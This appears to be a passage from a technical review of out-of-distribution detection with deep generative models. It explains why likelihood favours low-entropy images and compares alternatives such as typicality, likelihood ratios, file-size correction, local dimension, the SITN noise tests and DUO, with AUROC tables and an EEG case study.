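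The failure occurs even without a neural network. Wang, Dai and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10 in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, worse than the deep models they tested.

### Entropy and divergence

The pixel-variance argument described earlier fails as a general explanation, since faint noise reverses the order while barely changing the variance. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a more general account that needs only one line of algebra. Let $q$ be the distribution of some test images and $p$ the model's density. Writing $\log p$ as $\log q - \log(q/p)$ and averaging over images from $q$ gives

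$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)]$ is the entropy of the test images, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log (q(x)/p(x))]$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In coding terms, it is the extra length, beyond the entropy, from using a code designed for other images.

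The same formula applies to the training distribution $p^*$, so the test images have the higher average log-density whenever

$$H(p^*) - H(q) \;>\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

Training can reduce only $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$, the divergence of the training distribution from the model, and cannot change the entropy of either dataset. Even if the model is perfect and this divergence is zero, simpler data gets a higher average log-likelihood than the training images when its entropy is lower than theirs by more than its own divergence from the model.

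The two-band Gaussian example gives exact numbers. There the band variances were 1 and 0.01 for the training images and 0.8 and 0.006 for the simpler dataset. Take the model to be perfect. For Gaussians with variances $u_i$ and $v_i$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\frac{u_i}{v_i} - 1 - \ln\frac{u_i}{v_i}\right)$$

which comes to 103 nats. The entropy of the simpler images is 564 nats lower, so their average log-density is 564 − 103 = 461 nats higher. With the roles swapped, the more detailed images have 564 nats more entropy and a divergence of 140 nats. Both terms now lower their density, to 704 nats below that of the simpler training images. This is why the failure runs in only one direction.

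Unfamiliar images could score higher on average and still overlap heavily with familiar ones. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bound this overlap with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean. If the difference in log-density between a random unfamiliar image and a random familiar one has mean $\mu > 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the unfamiliar image scores higher with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the example, $\mu$ is 461 and $\sigma$ is 48, so the detector ranks at least 98.9 per cent of pairs incorrectly.

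The Glow scores allow a rough version of the calculation for real images. The flow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for house numbers, so their entropy can be no more than that. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.389 for the same images, so their divergence from the CIFAR-10 model must be at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per picture. The CIFAR-10 flow needs 3.464 for CIFAR-10 images. If each flow fits its own dataset about equally well, CIFAR-10's entropy is higher by about 3.464 − 2.057 = 1.407 bits per dimension. Subtracting 0.332 leaves 1.075, the observed gap in favor of house numbers. The divergence is large, but the difference in entropy is about four times as large, so the CIFAR-10 model still gives house numbers higher density.

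Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They also acknowledge that estimation error may contribute to the failure. If the two datasets do not overlap, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the divergence of house numbers from a perfect model would be infinite, but the divergence from the trained model is finite. But poor fit to the training photographs cannot be the whole cause. Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on clothing gave its own samples notably lower density than handwritten digits. A flow fits its own samples perfectly by definition, so their low density comes from their entropy alone.

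### Typicality tests

If familiar images have moderate density and simple unfamiliar ones have very high density, a detector could flag both extremes. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test of this kind, based on the idea that familiar images lie in the typical set and not necessarily at the densest points. For a single image, the score is

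$$T(x) = \left|\,-\log p(x) - \hat H\,\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. A large value marks the image as unfamiliar. Nalisnick and colleagues reported that their test detected the unfamiliar datasets in several of the difficult cases.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, applied the single-image typicality test to flows trained by flow matching. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting SVHN images rose from 0.105 with raw likelihood to 0.790 with typicality. For CelebA portraits it fell from 0.496 to 0.421, because the portraits' densities lie in the middle of CIFAR-10's wide range. In the SVHN comparison, the images the test rated most atypical were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, which had the highest densities of all.

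Typicality tests can also miss unfamiliar images that happen to have ordinary densities. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that typicality accounts for the entropy of the training images but not of the incoming ones, so the effects of low entropy and large divergence on density can cancel. In the two-band example, with noise of variance 0.0064, the simpler dataset's average log-density was only 36 nats below that of the training images, whose log-densities have a standard deviation of 39 nats. A typicality test could therefore barely separate the noisy images from the training images, even though the noisy images have 24 per cent more power in the fine band and 19 per cent less in the coarse band.

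Density of States Estimation (DoSE) extends typicality to several statistics. For a flow, it measures how common an image's log-likelihood, noise term and Jacobian term each are among training images, then combines the results. In tests by Bomatter and colleagues, it scored 0.802 against SVHN and 0.432 against the portraits, only slightly better than typicality.

### Likelihood ratios

Entropy drops out if a detector compares two models on the same image. For any reference model with density $r$,

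$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x) - \log r(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

because $H(q)$ appears in both averages and cancels. A low ratio then marks an image as unfamiliar. The cancellation holds for every reference, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a condition for good detection: unfamiliar images should not be much farther from the reference than the training images are.

The ideal reference would be a model of the unfamiliar images themselves. With the SVHN flow as reference, the average house number would score −0.332 bits per dimension, and the training photographs should score far above that. In practice nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar images will be. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) therefore used a background model, which is the same kind of autoregressive network trained on deliberately perturbed copies of the training images.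 The assumption is that the perturbation destroys the objects in a picture more than it changes the general statistics of the background. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the reasoning as a formula. If an image splits into an independent background $x_B$ and foreground $x_F$, then

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \log\frac{p(x_B)\,p(x_F)}{p_0(x_B)\,p_0(x_F)} \approx \log p(x_F) - \log p_0(x_F)$$

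where $p_0$ is the background model. The last step holds when both models give the background about the same probability.

The method significantly improved detection on images and DNA sequences in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, but it did much worse when Kamkari and colleagues applied it to flows. A CIFAR-10 flow reached an AUROC of only 0.299 against SVHN, and an SVHN flow's AUROC against CIFAR-10 fell from 0.987 with raw likelihood to 0.302. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that researchers had tuned such corrections to the dataset pairs on which raw likelihood fails and left out the pairs on which it works.

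The version for diffusion models has the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* introduced a Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio and reported results comparable to those of the best generative detectors of its time. When Kamkari and colleagues adapted the method, a ratio of this kind scored 0.829 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 0.326 when the datasets were swapped. They had to convert the method to a different formulation of diffusion models, which may account for some of the difference.

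### Correcting for file size

A compressor is also a probability model, so an ordinary image format can serve as the reference. Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits, from the model's own code length:

$$S(x) = \frac{-\log_2 p(x) - L(x)}{D}$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values. A high score means that the model describes the image poorly compared with what a general-purpose compressor achieves, which marks the image as unfamiliar. The method needs no second network and has no parameters to tune.

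Under Glow, the house numbers in SVHN take 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 images, so their average corrected score is higher only if their files are smaller by more than 1.075 bits per dimension. With the correction, house numbers usually do score higher. Using PNG files, Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.782 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, up from 0.105 without the correction.

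When the training images are simple, the correction removes useful information. An SVHN model gives CIFAR-10 images low density partly because they are complex, and subtracting the file size cancels much of that signal, which lowered the AUROC for this pair from 0.980 to 0.729. For a model trained on CelebA portraits, the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.728 to 0.224 against CIFAR-10 and from 0.179 to 0.077 against SVHN.

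Wang and colleagues obtained almost the opposite result for portraits. Using the autoregressive network PixelCNN++ and a generic compressor as reference, they measured 0.99 against CIFAR-10 and 1.00 against SVHN. The correction is exact only if each extra bit in the compressed file corresponds to one extra bit in the model's code. That ratio can differ between networks and between ways of preparing the images, which may explain why the same correction works in one study and fails in another.

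#### The ranking after correction

In 2026, Lu and colleagues tested how such a correction changes the ranking within a single dataset. Following Serrà and colleagues, they combined Glow's log-density with JPEG file size and ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the result. The corrected ranking still had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with JPEG simplicity, as well as 0.98 with the PixelCNN++ ranking and 0.86 with the diffusion model's ranking. They conclude that such corrections can move the boundary between two datasets without removing the preference for simple images.

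The 0.96 correlation is surprisingly high, because adding file size to the log-density should weaken the link with simplicity, yet PixelCNN++ with no correction reaches only 0.90. The correction may have the wrong sign. Lu and colleagues define their JPEG measure as the negative of file size, so adding it to the log-density would count simplicity twice. An even average of two scores that correlate at 0.90 would correlate at about 0.97 with each, close to the reported 0.96 and 0.98. Alternatively, JPEG sizes may vary much less than Glow's code lengths, in which case subtracting them would change the ranking little. Until someone rules out the sign error, the 0.96 is weak evidence against the correction itself.

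### Adding local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues keep the raw likelihood and add an estimate of local dimension. Local dimension stands in for volume, the part of probability mass that density leaves out. Their detector accepts an image only if both quantities are high enough. It flags the image if

$$\log p(x) < \psi_{L} \quad\text{or}\quad \widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) < \psi_{d}$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}$ is the estimated local dimension and the two $\psi$ values are thresholds. A house number passes the likelihood check but fails the dimension check. Noise has a high local dimension but fails the likelihood check.

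For a flow, the estimate comes from the Jacobian of the map from noise to images. The Jacobian's singular values measure how much the flow stretches the noise in each direction. The estimate is the number of singular values above a cut-off, which leaves out directions that are nearly flat. No single cut-off worked for every dataset, so Kamkari and colleagues chose the cut-off to make the estimates agree with those from an older method that examines the nearest neighbours of each training image.

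The table gives AUROC values for four detectors that all use the same flows.

| Detector | Clothing against digits | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| File-size correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Likelihood and local dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |

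On a diffusion model, the pairing raised the CIFAR-10 score against SVHN from 0.064 to 0.944.

Kamkari and colleagues' scoring method favours the detector with two thresholds, because for each false-alarm rate it uses the best detection rate that any pair of thresholds achieves. One such pair switches the dimension check off, so the combined detector can never score below raw likelihood. A real user would have to choose both thresholds without seeing any unfamiliar images. The dimension check also flags familiar images if they are simple enough, such as an aeroplane in an empty sky. Computation is another limit. Bomatter and colleagues note that constructing the full Jacobian is practical for Glow but prohibitive for large flow-matching models.

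### Testing the noise instead of the density

A detector can also use a generative model without its density. If a model predicts each pixel from earlier ones, its errors on familiar images should show no leftover pattern. Wang and colleagues subtract the predicted mean from each pixel, rescale the errors and compute the Box–Pierce statistic, a standard test for time series:

$$Q = D \sum_{l=1}^{L} \hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

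where $\hat\rho_l$ is the correlation between errors $l$ steps apart. A large $Q$ means that the errors still contain structure, so the image is probably unfamiliar. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.16 for raw likelihood to 0.83. With the plain Gaussian it rose from 0.02 to 0.95.

The Gaussian's success also means that a linear model using only correlations between pixels can distinguish the datasets, so a high AUROC on these pairs does not show that a detector recognizes what a picture contains. Wang and colleagues therefore built new tests in which familiar and unfamiliar images differ in subject but have similar backgrounds and textures.

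Bomatter and colleagues apply a related idea to flows in their method Signal in the Noise (SITN), which runs the flow backwards from an image to its point $z$ in noise space. If the flow is good and the image is familiar, the 3,072 values of $z$ should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and one image gives enough values to test this.

One test checks whether the values follow a bell curve. It computes the Anderson–Darling statistic, which measures how far their distribution departs from a standard Gaussian:

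$$A^2 = D\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{\left(F(t)-\Phi(t)\right)^2}{\Phi(t)\left(1-\Phi(t)\right)}\,\Phi'(t)\,dt$$

where $F(t)$ is the fraction of the $D$ values that lie below $t$, and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable does. The statistic is large when the values have the wrong mean, spread or shape.

The other test detects patterns across the picture. It divides the standard deviation of the power spectrum of $z$ by the spectrum's mean. Gaussian noise gives a ratio close to 1, and any regular pattern raises the ratio by concentrating power in a few waves. If one of 1,024 waves held all the power, the ratio would be about 32. SITN converts each statistic to its rank among held-out familiar images and uses the higher of the two ranks as the score. This lets the user set the false alarm rate without unfamiliar data.

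The following table gives AUROC values from Bomatter and colleagues, who used one flow-matching model for each training set.

| Trained on, tested against | Raw likelihood | Typicality | File-size correction | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
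| CelebA, SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

On the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C, raw likelihood scored 0.20 for Gaussian blur, because blurred images have higher density than the originals, while SITN scored 0.75. For Gaussian noise, raw likelihood had a perfect score and SITN scored 0.91. SITN averaged 0.85 over all 19 corruptions, compared with 0.59 for raw likelihood and 0.69 for typicality. Its weakest result was 0.60, for lowered contrast.

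SITN mostly avoids the complexity effect. Bomatter and colleagues plotted detection scores against PNG size for the CIFAR-10 test images and found a strong relationship for likelihood, typicality and DoSE, but not for SITN. The exception is images with large areas of constant colour. The flow fails to turn these areas into Gaussian noise, which Bomatter and colleagues attribute to the design of the network. As a result, SITN's bell-curve test can flag even familiar CIFAR-10 photographs as out-of-distribution.

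### Denoising error and feature sensitivity

With a diffusion model, a common alternative to density is to add noise to an image, let the network remove it, and measure the remaining error. Networks trained on familiar images should restore them best. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that this error can fail for much the same reason as likelihood. At any one noise level, the average error on unfamiliar images minus the average error on familiar ones is

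$$\Delta = (M_q - M_p) + G$$

Here $M_q$ is the error of the best possible denoiser for the unfamiliar images, $M_p$ is the corresponding error for the familiar images, and $G$ is the extra error from using the familiar images' denoiser on the unfamiliar ones. $G$ is never negative, but if the unfamiliar images are much easier to denoise, $M_q - M_p$ is negative and can outweigh $G$. The formula parallels the split into entropy and divergence, since summing $M_q$ over all noise levels with suitable weights gives the entropy, and summing $G$ the same way gives the divergence.

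Javid and colleagues estimated the terms for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The house numbers were so much easier to denoise that $G$ offset only 18 to 51 per cent of their advantage, and their error stayed lower than that of the CIFAR images.

DUO also measures how strongly the network's internal activations respond to small changes in the input. It shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions, records how the activations of one intermediate layer change, and adds up the strengths of the three largest independent responses. To see why this can help, suppose the familiar images lie on two parallel sheets and the unfamiliar ones lie halfway between. Heavy noise hides which sheet an image came from, so the denoiser outputs the midpoint, which is exactly right for the unfamiliar images. But near the midpoint, a small change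 in the input moves the output unusually far toward one sheet or the other.

The final score is a weighted sum of the two measurements after rescaling each on familiar images:

$$S = \gamma\, z_R + (1-\gamma)\, z_J$$

where $z_R$ is the denoising error, $z_J$ the sensitivity and $\gamma$ a weight between 0 and 1. Javid and colleagues choose the layer by checking which one best separates familiar images from rotated and flipped copies of themselves, so the method needs no unfamiliar images.

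Across 12 pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, DUO averaged an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method and 0.584 for the diffusion model's raw likelihood. DUO scored 0.986 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.995 with the roles swapped. A score that only measured complexity could not do well in both directions, because swapping the roles would turn a high AUROC into a low one. But the denoising half of DUO still favours easy images, and this test does not show how the combined score varies with complexity among familiar photographs. Pairs of similar complexity also remain hard to tell apart. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, DUO scored 0.657 against CIFAR-10 and 0.544 against CelebA.

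Some of the high scores may reflect how the images were resized. DUO and an earlier method, DiffPath, both scored 1.000 with CelebA as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. Bomatter and colleagues report that DiffPath's AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 in its developers' own tests when they shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones. Enlarging blurs images, which gives a detector an easy clue unrelated to their content.

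Raw scores are also hard to compare between studies. The diffusion likelihood that Javid and colleagues used as a baseline scored 0.545 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while the one Kamkari and colleagues used scored 0.064.

### The same failure in brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a flow-matching model on two-second EEG segments from 19 channels, each sampled 100 times per second. The recordings came from a hospital collection with more than 2,300 patients. Bomatter and Gouk then altered the test recordings in ways that could occur by accident in a clinic.

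The model gave smoothed recordings higher likelihood than the originals. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.143 when the signal was resampled to 200 values per second, which makes it look stretched and smooth to the model. When all frequencies above 15 cycles per second were removed, the AUROC was 0.016, and 0.007 on a second hospital's data. The segments with the highest likelihood were completely flat, and those with the lowest contained large electrical artefacts.

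Removing activity below 8 cycles per second also raised the likelihood, giving an AUROC of 0.367. The Gaussian formula predicts this, since any filter that only shrinks coefficients raises the density. Likelihood did detect changes that mixed up the channels, with an AUROC of 0.823 for a complete shuffle, because these create combinations of signals to which the model assigns low density. On the resampled recordings, raw likelihood became a worse detector as the training set grew, so a shortage of training data does not explain the failure.

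The alternatives to raw likelihood performed much as they did on images. Typicality scored 0.975 on the strongest smoothing but did no better than guessing on a mild filter at 45 cycles per second. SITN scored 0.990 on the strongest smoothing and 0.822 on the mild filter.

Bomatter and Gouk also measured the effect on a classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal. Its accuracy was 80.5 per cent on unaltered recordings and 67.5 per cent on a mixture of those and copies resampled to 200 values per second. After the recordings that SITN flagged were rejected, 49.5 per cent of the mixture remained, and the classifier's accuracy on it was 80.7 per cent.
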